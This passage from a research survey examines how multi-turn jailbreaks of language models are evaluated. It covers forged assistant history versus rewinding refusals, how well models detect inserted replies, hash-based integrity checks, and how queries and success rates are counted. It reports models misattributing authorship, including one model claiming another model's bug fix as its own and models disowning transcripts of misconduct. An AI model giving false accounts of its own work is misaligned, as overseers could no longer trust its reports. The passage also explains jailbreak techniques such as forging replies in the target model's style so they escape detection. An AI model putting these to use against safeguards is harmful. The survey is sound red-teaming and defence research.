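Li, Zhang and colleagues write that this step "does not modify the model's responses themselves" and only controls which past turns the model sees, but their formula keeps the refused message in the history and follows it with a reply that the target model never gave. STAR's results therefore belong with those of attackers who are allowed to forge replies, yet the paper compares them with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming without mentioning the difference in permissions.

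That difference could account for STAR's whole lead. On HarmBench, STAR beat the best earlier attack by 0.2 points on GPT-4o, 0.5 on Llama 3 70B, 3.5 on Llama 3 8B, 6.1 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.7 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. No experiment in the paper removes only the substitution. The closest one removes STAR's retries, and the success rate on Llama 3 8B fell by 19.7 points. Li, Zhang and colleagues explain that refusals then stay in the history, but the attack also loses up to three extra tries at a turn, so the drop reflects both changes.

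### Changing the replies after the conversation

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a refusal more directly by inserting one into existing conversations and keeping the final message the same. Compliance fell wherever they put the refusal, and it fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening part of the conversation. They show the size of these effects only in a chart. Shuffling the parts of the conversation also reduced compliance, so an inserted refusal may reduce it partly by interrupting the story. Inserting a harmless remark of similar length would have tested this.

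Li, Zhang and colleagues also measured Llama 3 8B's internal activations along a direction that earlier research had linked to refusing. The final-layer value was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after STAR's first exchange, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. Nearly all of the decline happened by the end of the first exchange, when there was almost no conversation history. The softened wording and the persona are therefore a more likely cause of that first drop than the model's own compliant replies, to which the researchers attribute the decline.

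In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on conversations with no harmful requests. They gave models tasks such as writing code or a database query, with the requirements spread over several messages. After each conversation, they replaced every assistant reply except the last with a one-word acknowledgment, then sent the same user messages again and had the model write a new final answer.

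Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval for the increase was 0.013 to 0.041. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls, but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks and by 0.149 overall for DeepSeek V3.2. Among tasks graded as right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

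Shorter histories don't seem to explain the increase. On a subset of 264 conversations, the one-word replies raised the average score by 0.069. Repeating the word until each reply was as long as the original raised it by 0.068.

Li, Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task in one message. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation improved the result, 10.8% made it worse and 57.6% changed nothing. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly and compared each edited version with the original run. Some would have improved on a second try without any edit. When the researchers repeated 60 of the edits with the largest effects, only 43 gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

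The experiment can't show how much a refusal matters, because the tasks gave the models little reason to refuse. It does show that a harmless substitute can affect later replies, since it can remove a mistake the model would have built on or information the model needed.

### Sending the later messages without the earlier ones

To measure the effect of history more broadly, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, compared full conversations with the last prompt sent on its own. They wrote 1,500 scripts of five prompts each. In 1,000 scripts, the user asks general questions about a crime, then requests methods, supposedly for professional research. In the other 500, the user claims to be confused by an offensive belief and finally asks for a first-person defense of it.

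| Target model | Illegal activities: last prompt only | Illegal activities: full conversation | Offensive content: last prompt only | Offensive content: full conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 78.8% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
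| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For illegal activities, the earlier exchanges helped the attacker on every GPT model, by as much as 32.8 points. For offensive content, they made GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini less likely to comply. The comparison removes the earlier questions along with the replies, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

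The last prompt repeats the pretext from the conversation, so a model that receives only this prompt still sees it. The table might show a larger effect if the comparison were with a plain harmful request. The judge's criteria were also lenient. For illegal activities, it counted any hint of practical help as a success, and for offensive content, it treated quotation marks or asterisks as evidence that the model had written the article. The absolute rates are therefore less reliable than the differences between the two conditions.

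Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest a defense in which the safety system checks the last message without the earlier conversation. This defense has limits, since GPT-5 complied in their tests with 28.9% of the final prompts about illegal activities even when given those prompts alone.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how many of the later messages an attack needs once the attacker has found them. They took successful conversations, dropped the earliest user messages and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the target model wrote new replies. They call the smallest number of messages that still works the effective horizon:

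$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min \{\, k : \tilde{v}_k \ge v - \epsilon \,\}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the judge's score for the original attack, $\tilde{v}_k$ is the score when the attacker sends only the last $k$ messages, and $\epsilon$ is the largest decrease that still counts as the same result. If the last two messages of a five-message attack are enough to reproduce its result but the last one alone isn't, the horizon is 2, or 40% of the attack's length.

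For X-Teaming's 111 successful five-message attacks against Llama 3.3 70B, the average was 51%, or between two and three messages. More than half of the two-message attacks worked with the second message alone. The shares were similar for TROJail, which trains its attacker model, against Llama 3.1 8B.

The method is biased toward short horizons. Each shortened version gets newly sampled replies, so a lucky success with one or two messages counts even if the same messages would usually fail. An attack that can't be repeated at any length has no horizon, so it can't raise the average. Wei, Lee and Erichson acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. They also stress that messages that aren't needed to repeat an attack may have been needed to discover it.

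Their second experiment bears more directly on the dispute about rewinding. They ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, an attack from the team behind ActorAttack, on 159 HarmBench goals for five exchanges. Attacks that failed got up to five more exchanges, starting from one of three histories. The next table shows how much the additional exchanges raised the success rate, averaged over six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

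| History when the attack continues | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| All five exchanges | +8.8 points | +14.2 points |
| Everything up to the highest-scoring exchange | +10.5 points | +14.2 points |
| Only the messages needed to reach that score again | +17.4 points | +19.2 points |

Rewinding to the best exchange added 1.7 points for X-Teaming and nothing for ActorBreaker. The discarded exchanges had failed to improve on the best score, though they weren't necessarily refusals. Dropping unneeded early messages as well helped more. That option also has an advantage over the other two, because finding the shorter history takes extra queries to the target model, and each query is another chance to get a reply that suits the attacker.

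### What fixed user messages leave out

When researchers change a reply and resend the old user messages, the user can't react to the change, which Li, Li and colleagues name as a limitation of their experiment. In the bookshop example, suppose the customer's recorded third message apologizes for asking about the murderer and tries a different approach. If a researcher replaces the refusal with a remark about the novel's reviews, the apology no longer makes sense. A real customer might have asked whether any reviewer had guessed the ending. The replay would then understate how much the replacement helps an attacker.

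When Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted a refusal, they left the final message unchanged. A real attacker could have responded to the refusal by rewording the request or offering a new excuse, so the test may exaggerate how well a refusal protects the model later on.

The problem is smaller for attacks that follow a script. The attacker in *Jigsaw Puzzles* sends the same fragments whatever the model replies, and the user in the five-prompt conversations likewise sends the same prompts. Comparisons from these tests are realistic for a scripted attacker but may not apply to one who adapts to the model's replies.

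R3's ablation and the continuation experiment by Wei, Lee and Erichson show how much an attacker gains from being able to delete exchanges. They can't isolate how the target model responds to a refusal in its history, because the attacker reacts to each reply and so the attacker's messages differ between the conditions.

### How large the effect is

Removing or replacing unhelpful replies usually helps the attacker, but the gain varies widely. The average gain was about 5 points in *Jigsaw Puzzles*, 6 in GRAF, 15 in R3's ablation and between 0 and 2 in the continuation experiment. For the models tested, a typical gain seems to be a few points, though some combinations of model and attack produced much larger gains.

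The effect of changing earlier replies can vary between tests of the same model. The attack success rate against GPT-4o rose 19.5 points when *Jigsaw Puzzles* replaced the model's refusals, but only 4 points with GRAF's changes to the history. Timing may be one reason, since the refusals in *Jigsaw Puzzles* came immediately before the final message, and the insertion test on STAR's conversations also found a strong effect for late refusals. GRAF also had less room for improvement because its fixed plan already succeeded on 78% of goals against GPT-4o.

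The results of R3's ablation and the continuation experiment differ most clearly on rewinding. R3 can delete each failed exchange before it affects the next one, whereas the continuation experiment lets failures build up for five exchanges and then removes them once. The continuation experiment also uses mostly newer models. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

None of these studies ran the same attack on the same models with refusals kept, removed and replaced. They therefore don't measure how much more often an attack succeeds when the tester can replace a refusal with a forged reply instead of only deleting it by rewinding. Readers also can't convert a success rate from one set of rules to another by subtracting a standard number of points.

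## Whether models recognise replies they did not write

Forged history can substitute for a real conversation only if the target model responds to the forged replies as it would to its own. If the model detects that someone else wrote them, it may respond more cautiously than it would after its own replies, and the test then measures how it reacts to tampering.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured how often models distinguish their own past output from text that someone inserted or changed. They call this ability prefill awareness, and they use "prefill" broadly to include complete forged turns earlier in a conversation.

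### A benchmark of harmless preferences

Harmful requests are a poor way to measure whether models recognise forged replies. A model that refuses to continue a conversation in which it apparently helped with a fraud may have recognised the forgery, or it may refuse to help with fraud no matter who wrote the earlier reply. Political opinions raise a similar problem, because a model may reject an opinion that conflicts with its trained character whether or not it recognises the forgery.

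The benchmark therefore uses trivial choices, such as between a wildflower garden and a manicured lawn. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and 1,527 remained in the final set. Wang and colleagues asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences. A forged reply that favors the other option conflicts with what the model would normally choose but gives it no reason to refuse.

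The researchers inserted text in three places. Tampered reasoning began a train of thought that leaned toward one option and broke off mid-sentence. A tampered answer was an ordinary prefill of about 25 words. A tampered earlier turn was a complete reply choosing an option, after which the user asked for one final answer. This is the closest of the three to the forged replies in jailbreak tests. The tampered reasoning is less realistic for Claude because the researchers had to put it in a visible block in the reply instead of in the model's hidden reasoning.

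### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. To measure detection, they asked the model, after it had answered, whether it had written all of its earlier text. The model had to reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. To measure resistance, they had GPT-5 judge whether the model's final choice differed from the one in the inserted text.

Whether a model acts on a forged reply is separate from whether it treats the reply as its own. If someone forges a reply in which the bookshop's model offers to name the murderer, the model might name him and later deny having made the offer, or it might decline to name him while still treating the offer as its own.

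The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text opposed its preference.

| Inserted text | Flagged when asked | Resisted without flagging | Flagged but went along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 35% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 28% | 4% |

Opus 4.5 never flagged text that it had really written. To combine the two kinds of error, Wang and colleagues use balanced accuracy:

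$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of forged text flagged} + \text{share of genuine text accepted})$$

Suppose a model sees 100 forged conversations and 100 genuine ones. If it flags 35 of the forged ones and none of the genuine ones, its balanced accuracy is (35% + 100%) / 2 = 67.5%. A model that always answers "not me" catches every forgery but also flags every genuine conversation, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing.

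Opus 4.5 scored between 55% and 68%, depending on where the text was inserted, with the 55% for earlier turns. That score was close to chance because the model missed most forgeries, but it raised no false alarms, so a "not me" answer from Opus 4.5 was strong evidence of tampering in this benchmark.

When earlier turns were forged, Opus 4.5 neither resisted nor flagged the forgery in roughly 63% of cases. It resisted without flagging the forgery in 28% and flagged it in the remaining 9% or so.

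The wording of the question matters a great deal. For forged earlier turns, Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy rose to between 69% and 72% when the question explained how such tampering works and what signs to look for, or when the model could reason before answering. Leaving out any mention of an attack lowered its scores. When it could reason before answering, it detected 95% of the tampered reasoning.

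A system message warning the model about possible insertions also raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45. But in the earlier-turn setup, the warning led Opus 4.5 to abandon its own choice in 12% of conversations with no tampering, up from 1% without the warning.

Other researchers also warn the model about possible tampering. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tells Llama 3.1 70B that there is a 50% chance researchers wrote the beginning of its response, then asks it to judge whether they did. This is a reasonable way to test what a model can detect, but a jailbreaker wouldn't warn the model.

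### The cues that models use

The 95% figure is weak evidence about forged earlier replies. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged tampered reasoning, 97% of its explanations mentioned an unusual structure, mainly the visible reasoning block, which it rarely writes for casual questions. A forged earlier turn contains no such block. For forged turns, 69% of the explanations mentioned a style that didn't sound like Opus 4.5, and 50% mentioned a contradiction between the forged reply and the model's own later answer. Where the explanation mentioned a contradiction, the model may have noticed the forgery only because it had already resisted it.

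Explanations like these may not reveal what led the model to its answer, but experiments support the idea that style matters. When another model rewrote the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold. Opus 4.5's resistance to the text hardly changed, and depended mainly on whether the text opposed its preference.

Imitating the target's style, by contrast, made insertions harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write the insertions itself, with five of its own ordinary replies as examples, detection fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of the answer, and from 9% to 0% for earlier turns. In jailbreak tests, another model often writes the forged replies, as in the attack by Miao and colleagues, but a more careful attacker could match each target's style.

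Four of the eight models in the benchmark, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost no insertions when asked the standard question. They were still sensitive to some differences in style. Gemma flagged only 1% of insertions written in capital letters with exclamation marks, but 96% of those in a cute internet dialect full of stutters and misspellings.

Wang and colleagues also tried 331 questions on morality and on traits such as power-seeking. With tampered reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. In one example, a forged earlier reply called it immoral to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and said it had overthought the question. A model can therefore reject almost everything objectionable in a forged history without recognizing the forgery, which supports building the main benchmark from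 harmless choices.

### Longer and more realistic transcripts

Recognition rates look much higher in tests with serious misconduct, but they are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent committing misconduct, such as sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. They cut each transcript short, had a model continue it, and asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 denied writing them in 88% of the transcripts.

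This experiment has no control for false positives because the researchers had no comparable misconduct that Opus 4.5 had actually committed. A model that denied all wrongdoing would score 100%, so the 88% could reflect recognition, a reluctance to accept blame, or both.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript of an ordinary coding task as their own if the work had succeeded than if it had failed. In one case, Gemini claimed a bug fix that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had made and wrote that it remembered the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, disowned even most of its own successful work. If a model tends to deny its failures, it may also deny writing a harmful reply that it did write when a tester asks about it.

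Testing software can also reveal that a reply was inserted. Wang and colleagues used Inspect, an open-source program for running model evaluations. When Inspect reloaded conversations written by GPT-5.2 and sent them to another provider's model, it could append a tag containing a message identifier to each assistant turn. Inspect's transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the receiving model could read it, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as a reason for answering "not me".

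On everyday chats, Opus 4.5's attribution rate fell from 34% to 10% when the tags were removed. On coding tasks it rose from 43% to 51%, though each of the coding figures comes from only 47 transcripts. Testers who replay or edit conversations should therefore inspect the raw request, since a readable transcript may omit details that affect the model's attribution.

Wang and colleagues tested 14 models on the same 198 conversations from public collections, after replacing one assistant reply in each, usually with text from another model. They asked each model how likely it was that someone had replaced the reply. Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced reply a higher likelihood than an original one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o did worse than guessing. But the tested model hadn't written the original replies either, so the experiment measured whether a model could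 spot a reply that didn't match the rest of the conversation, which it can do without recognising its own writing.

In another version of the same experiment, the user didn't ask about tampering and only asked the model to continue helping. All 14 models mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of their continuations. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had replaced a reply with an unrelated passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when it wasn't asked, it continued with the original subject and didn't comment on the passage.

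The version without the question is closer to a jailbreak, where nobody asks the model who wrote its replies. There was little sign that models acted on a suspicion without mentioning it. On average, they continued without questioning the earlier text about as often after a replaced reply as after an original one.

### Checks by the software that stores the history

The software that stores a conversation can detect forged replies without relying on the model's judgment. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) studied a check related to the signatures that Russinovich and Salem proposed. After each turn, the software stores a digest, a short code calculated from the full text of the history. Before the next request, it calculates the digest again. If the two differ, it replaces the altered history with the last clean version.

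Their detection theorem states that this check flags every altered history and never flags an unaltered one. The theorem relies on a digest function for which finding two texts with the same digest is practically impossible. It also assumes that the attacker can change the stored history but not the stored digests, and doesn't control the program that assembles the conversation. The theorem covers only unauthorized changes, so if a false statement enters the history in the normal way, the digest will still match.

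Giovanny and colleagues built a test harness, a program that runs the same attacks against different defenses. The main results for the digest check agree with the theorem:

| Situation | Sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Altered history, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 126 of 126 |
| Altered history, GPT-5.4 Mini | 126 of 126 |
| Unaltered history, both models | 0 of 600 |
| Attacker also replaces the stored digest | 0 of 20 |
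| False claim arrives in the new user message | 0 of 20 |

The results for the two models are identical, as expected, because the check does not use the model. The last two rows show the check's limits. The theorem assumes that an attacker cannot replace the digest, and typing the false claim into a new message does not change the stored history. The fake dialogues that Wei and colleagues typed into a single message would pass the check for the same reason.

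Four older defenses against injected instructions did much worse at this task, flagging only 10% of altered histories but 35% to 50% of harmless sessions. The digest check had no false alarms but made a typical turn 12% to 14% slower, exceeding the study's 5% limit.

The check helps an application protect its own records. The bookshop could use it to detect tampering with its database, but it wouldn't stop a developer from writing an entire conversation and sending it to a provider. The theorem assumes that the program assembling the history is honest, and in this case the developer controls that program.

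Some applications need such protection. Giovanny and colleagues cite a study by Kaya and colleagues (2026), who examined 17 chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites and found that eight didn't protect the conversation history from changes. If the bookshop used one of those eight, a customer with some technical skill might be able to forge replies after all.

The harness also recorded whether models adopted false claims. Its figures for undefended models come from a companion study, *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026). When the attacker replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a false one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the claim in 0.1% of its later replies, and GLM-4.5-Air in 2.5%. When the attacker instead sent a message ordering the model to treat the claim as true, the rates were 94% for Gemini and 84% for GLM.

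The low rates don't show that the models recognised the forgery. In the arithmetic version, the forged answer claimed that 1 + 1 = 1, which a model can reject because it is false. The forged history also contradicted itself. The attacker had changed the model's fourth answer, but the next user message attributed the claim to the first answer, which was unchanged.

### How forged history can mislead in both directions

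If a model recognizes forged replies and becomes more careful, a test can make it look safer than it is in real conversations. Let $d$ be the share of forged conversations that the model recognizes, $a$ the attack's success rate when it doesn't recognize them, and $b$ the success rate when it does. The test then measures

$$\text{ASR} = (1-d)\,a + d\,b$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time when the model takes the forged replies for its own and 10% of the time when it recognises them as forged. If the model recognises 30% of the forgeries, the measured success rate is 38%, but it would be 50% if the same replies came from a genuine conversation. If the model recognises only 9%, as Opus 4.5 did with forged earlier turns under the standard question, the measured rate is about 46%.

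The example assumes that the model's answer to a direct question shows what it noticed during the attack. Evidence on unprompted behavior suggests that the effect could be even smaller. Recognition is therefore unlikely to lower the measured success rate much for most of the models tested, though a clumsy forgery or a telltale tag could increase the error.

The opposite error, overstating the risk, occurs when the model accepts a forged reply that it would almost never write. Suppose the bookshop's model names the murderer in half of the conversations that contain a forged offer to do so. If it would make that offer in only one of 1,000 real conversations, a customer who can only send messages would get the name this way about once in 2,000 conversations. The 50% rate is correct for conversations that already contain the offer, but it greatly exaggerates the risk from that customer.

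The preference benchmark has this problem by design. It keeps only questions that a model answered the same way all seven times, so the model would rarely give the opposing replies. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 resisted less on questions where its preference was less consistent, while its detection rate hardly changed. A forged reply may steer a model more easily when that model could plausibly have written it.

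Both errors can occur in the same test, and they may not cancel out. To separate them, a tester could compare the target model's behavior after rare harmful replies it really wrote with its behavior after forged replies of similar content. The tester would have to search for the real replies, which an attacker who rewinds already collects. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Giovanny and colleagues made this comparison for harmful requests.

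Whether these are errors depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure what an API caller can achieve with forged replies, it doesn't matter that the model would never have written them. Recognising the forgery is then part of the model's defence, and the success rate should reflect its effect. The result still applies only to forgeries of similar quality, because a model that detects another model's style may miss a good imitation of its own.

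Recognition could also affect comparisons between models. In the experiment by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, forged dialogues worked far less often on two Claude models than on GPT-5. Recognition may explain part of the gap, since recent Claude models were among the best at detecting inserted text. But Opus 4.5 resisted objectionable text even when it mistook that text for its own, so a stronger tendency to refuse is at least as plausible an explanation. Testers could help distinguish these explanations by asking each model afterward who wrote the earlier replies, provided they also ask about genuine conversations.

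## How turns, retries and restarts are counted

Suppose two customers each produce a transcript in which the bookshop's model names the murderer in the fifth turn, counting each exchange as one turn. The first customer used rewinds. Her first conversation failed after five exchanges, so she started a second, in which she took back three refused messages and ended with five exchanges. The second customer forged four exchanges and sent them with one real request.

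The transcripts are equally long, but the customer who forged the history needed one target query, while the customer who used rewinds needed 13. Five of those 13 were in the failed conversation, five stayed in the second conversation, and she took back the other three.

| Unit | Attack with rewinds | Attack with forged history |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in the surviving transcript | 5 | 5 |
| Target queries | 13 | 1 |
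| Retries | 3 | 0 |
| Conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Strategies | 2, if she made a new plan after the first failure | 1 |
| Calls to an attacker model | 13, if it writes one message per call | 1, if it writes the whole history in one call |
| Calls to a judge model | 13, if it checks every reply | 1 |

A strategy here is a plan the attacker makes before a conversation starts, such as a persona and an outline of what to ask. If models do the writing and judging, the attack with rewinds takes 39 model calls. A paper could correctly describe it as 2 conversations, 5 turns, 13 queries or 39 calls.

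Zhang and colleagues list turns, retries, interactions with the target model and strategies as separate resources, because more of any of them lets the attacker explore more conversations. A limit on one may not limit the others. With three retries per turn, for example, each turn can take four queries, so a five-turn conversation can take 20. Their "limited" setting therefore also caps the total at ten interactions. An attacker who uses every retry on the first two turns has only two queries left.

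Crescendomation's limit of ten rewinds applies to the whole conversation, so the attacker can use all ten on one difficult turn. A cap on target queries, like the 20 per run in the R3 experiments, covers both turns and retries.

### Which calls a query count includes

Some papers use "query" for more than requests to the target model. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIP, an attack in which the target model supplies the material that other attacks get from a separate attacker model. The paper reports an average of 7.9 queries per successful jailbreak on AdvBench, compared with 9.5 for X-Teaming and 35.3 for PAIR, a single-turn attack that keeps refining one prompt.

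These figures include calls to the attacker model, if there is one. SLIP's figure also includes calls to a small model that repairs badly formatted replies. About 24% of replies needed this repair. SLIP's figure excludes calls to the three models that judge each answer by vote.

This count is useful to someone who pays for the calls, but a provider watching for attacks sees only the queries to the target model. If X-Teaming makes at least one attacker call for every message it sends, fewer than five of its 9.5 queries go to the target. Without the repair calls, SLIP still needs about six. So although SLIP has the lowest count in the paper, X-Teaming may well send fewer queries to the target.

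The SLIP attack also asks each target model for starting material only once and reuses the reply for every goal, so this opening exchange adds almost no queries per goal. If the model refuses, SLIP writes the exchange into the history anyway, so a successful transcript can begin with a forged turn that doesn't show up in the query count.

### Budgets in published tests

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, present a defense that trains a model to look for signs of manipulation in the conversation before it replies. They tested it with seven multi-turn attacks, each with its own budget. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, trained a small model to carry out attacks and compared it with earlier methods, allowing one attempt of at most five turns per goal. (Their method is also called TRACE but has no connection to the defense.)

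The last column of the table multiplies out the limits.

| Test | Attack | Attempts per goal | Limit on each attempt | Most exchanges per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miah and colleagues | X-Teaming | 3 | 7 turns | 21 |
| Miah and colleagues | Crescendo | 3 | 10 rounds | 30 |
| Miah and colleagues | ActorAttack | 3 | 5 turns and 2 closing requests | 21, plus rewritten questions |
| Miah and colleagues | Chain of Attacks | 3 | 10 iterations of up to 5 rounds | 150 |
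| Miah and colleagues | ICON | 6 | 3 turns | 12 to 18 |
| Miah and colleagues | FITD | 3 | 35 queries | 105 |
| Miah and colleagues | AMA | 9 | 3 rounds | 27 |
| He and colleagues | Their own attack | 1 | 5 turns | 5 |
| He and colleagues | Crescendo | 1 | 5 turns and 1 rewind | 6 |
| Kulshreshtha and colleagues | SLIP | 1 search | 3 levels of branching | More than 1,000 |

The word "attempt" can mean different things within one attack. Three of ICON's six attempts are new three-turn conversations, while the other three only rework the third message. The total is 12 queries if the attack sends only the reworked message and 18 if it replays the first two messages each time. An attempt in FITD nominally has eight turns, and the rest of its 35 queries deal with refusals.

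SLIP's figure is a theoretical maximum. Its search can branch six ways at each step, so it would send the target more than 1,000 queries if every request got a usable reply but none succeeded.

Miah and colleagues warn that success rates for different attacks are "not always directly cross-comparable" because the budgets and stopping rules differ. Results for the same attack in different papers are not always comparable either. Crescendo's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 74.2% in the test by Miah and colleagues. On HarmBench, it was 60.8% in the test by Kulshreshtha and colleagues and 22.6% in the test by He and colleagues.

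The number of conversations can explain only part of this range. If one conversation succeeds 22.6% of the time, at least one of three independent conversations will succeed at most 54% of the time, well below 74.2%. Miah and colleagues also allowed longer conversations and used a different attacker model, judge and set of goals. Neither test gave Crescendo the ten conversations per task used in the original experiments.

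### When an attack stops

An attack needs one rule for ending a conversation and another for ending the series of attempts. He et al. end a conversation as soon as a reply passes a harmfulness threshold. Their trained attacker averaged 3.18 turns against a limit of five, so using the turn limit as a measure of effort can overstate what an attack takes.

In the tests by Miah and colleagues, X-Teaming and Crescendo make all three attempts even if the first succeeds, while the other five attacks stop after a success. Suppose X-Teaming succeeds at the fourth turn of its first attempt and then fails twice at the seven-turn limit. It has used 18 turns, but would have used four if it had stopped after the success. The goal counts as achieved either way, so the stopping rule changes the measured effort but not the attack success rate.

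Stopping after the first success saves money but discards information. A goal that the attack would have achieved in all three attempts looks the same as one it achieved by luck on the first.

### Which reply counts

A test can count a success if any reply in the conversation is harmful, or only if the last one is. Suppose an attacker holds ten conversations. In two of them, the last reply is harmful, and in three others, an earlier reply is harmful but the last one isn't. The success rate is 50% if any reply counts and 20% if only the last one does.

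*SEMA-Auto* argues for scoring only the last reply. If a harmful reply at any turn counts as a success, a single attack gets several chances, and an attacker with no turn limit could keep asking until one reply happened to be harmful. The paper treats the result under a limit of $N$ turns as equivalent to a single-turn attacker's ASR@N. Scoring only the last reply allows single-turn and multi-turn attackers to be compared at ASR@1.

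The argument is sound when the attacker asks for the harmful content in every message, but many multi-turn attacks don't work that way. A five-turn Crescendo conversation, for example, may contain only one or two real attempts to get the content. Scoring only the last reply also ignores harm done in earlier replies. If the bookshop's model names the murderer in its third reply and apologizes in its fifth, the customer still knows the name.

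He et al. instead make the number of chances roughly equal. They count a success at any of the five turns, but adjust the single-turn attacks to make about as many calls to the target model. PAIR, for example, gets five tries at refining its prompt.

The two scoring rules give the same result if the attacker recognizes a success and stops there, because the harmful reply is then the last one. A person can often recognize a success by reading the reply, but an automated attack relies on a judge inside its loop, which can be wrong. *SEMA-Auto* reran X-Teaming's judge on replies where it had decided to stop the attack, and the judge made the same decision 92% of the time.

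Checking every reply also gives the final judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in about 10% of harmless five-turn conversations. With 50 harmless replies per goal, it will flag at least one reply for about 64% of goals.

Tests with several runs per goal also differ in how they count success. Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran each experiment five times and reported the average success rate, whereas the Context Compliance Attack counted as successful on a goal if at least one of its five runs succeeded.

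### How restarts raise the success rate

With five independent runs, as in the Context Compliance Attack, an attack that has a 20% chance of succeeding on each run has a chance of $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, of succeeding at least once.

This formula works for a published average only if every goal has the same chance of success per run. Suppose the average is 20% because half the goals have a 40% chance per run and the other half have none. After five runs, the attacker has achieved about 92% of the vulnerable goals, or 46% of all goals. If the attack instead always succeeds on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, the rate stays at 20% however many runs are made.

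In general, if one run succeeds against goal $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected rate over $n$ goals is

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(1-p_i)^k\right)$$

For independent runs, this is highest when all the goals have the same chance of success. Any difference between goals lowers it, so extrapolating from the average gives only an upper limit.

Results from He and colleagues show the size of the error. They ran their attacks three times on each of 159 HarmBench goals and used the same runs to calculate both the average success rate for one run and the share of goals achieved at least once. The last column shows the at-least-once share predicted from the average alone.

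| Attacker | Target model | Average of single runs | At least one success in three | Predicted from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, no attack training | Qwen2.5 7B | 44.9% | 76.1% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, no attack training | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% | 40.9% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, no attack training | gpt-oss-20B | 22.6% | 42.1% | 53.7% |
| TROJail | gpt-oss-20B | 68.5% | 84.9% | 96.9% |

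The predictions are 7 to 14 points too high after only three runs. If testers publish the number of successes for each goal, readers can estimate the rate for any smaller number of runs without this guesswork.

The gain from restarting also depends on what changes between runs. In this experiment, the target model always output its most likely next word, so repeating the same messages would have produced much the same replies. The runs differed mainly because the attacker worded its messages differently. In a chat product that samples its replies, an attacker could also benefit from resending exactly the same messages.

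An attacker who learns from earlier runs can exceed the upper limit because the runs are not independent. Miah and colleagues tested their defended version of Llama 3.1 8B with AutoDAN-Turbo, a single-turn attack that collects and reuses strategies. The attack succeeded on 11.7% of goals within three attempts and 38.3% within ten. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of 11.7% within three would imply at most about 34% within ten. Learning could explain the difference, but it is only about five of the 120 goals and may be due to chance.

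Extra attempts help an attacker most against models that resist the early ones. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found that doubling the limit from 10 to 20 attempts per goal raised the success rate very little against Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Against more resistant models, a low limit reduced the success rate considerably. Limiting attempts therefore helps a defender more if the model is already hard to jailbreak.

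### Effort per success

Some papers combine effort and success in one number, but they differ in how they count failed attacks. Suppose an attacker achieves five goals with four queries each and gives up on five others after 20 queries each. The average is four queries if only the successful attacks are counted, but 24 queries per success if all 120 queries are included.

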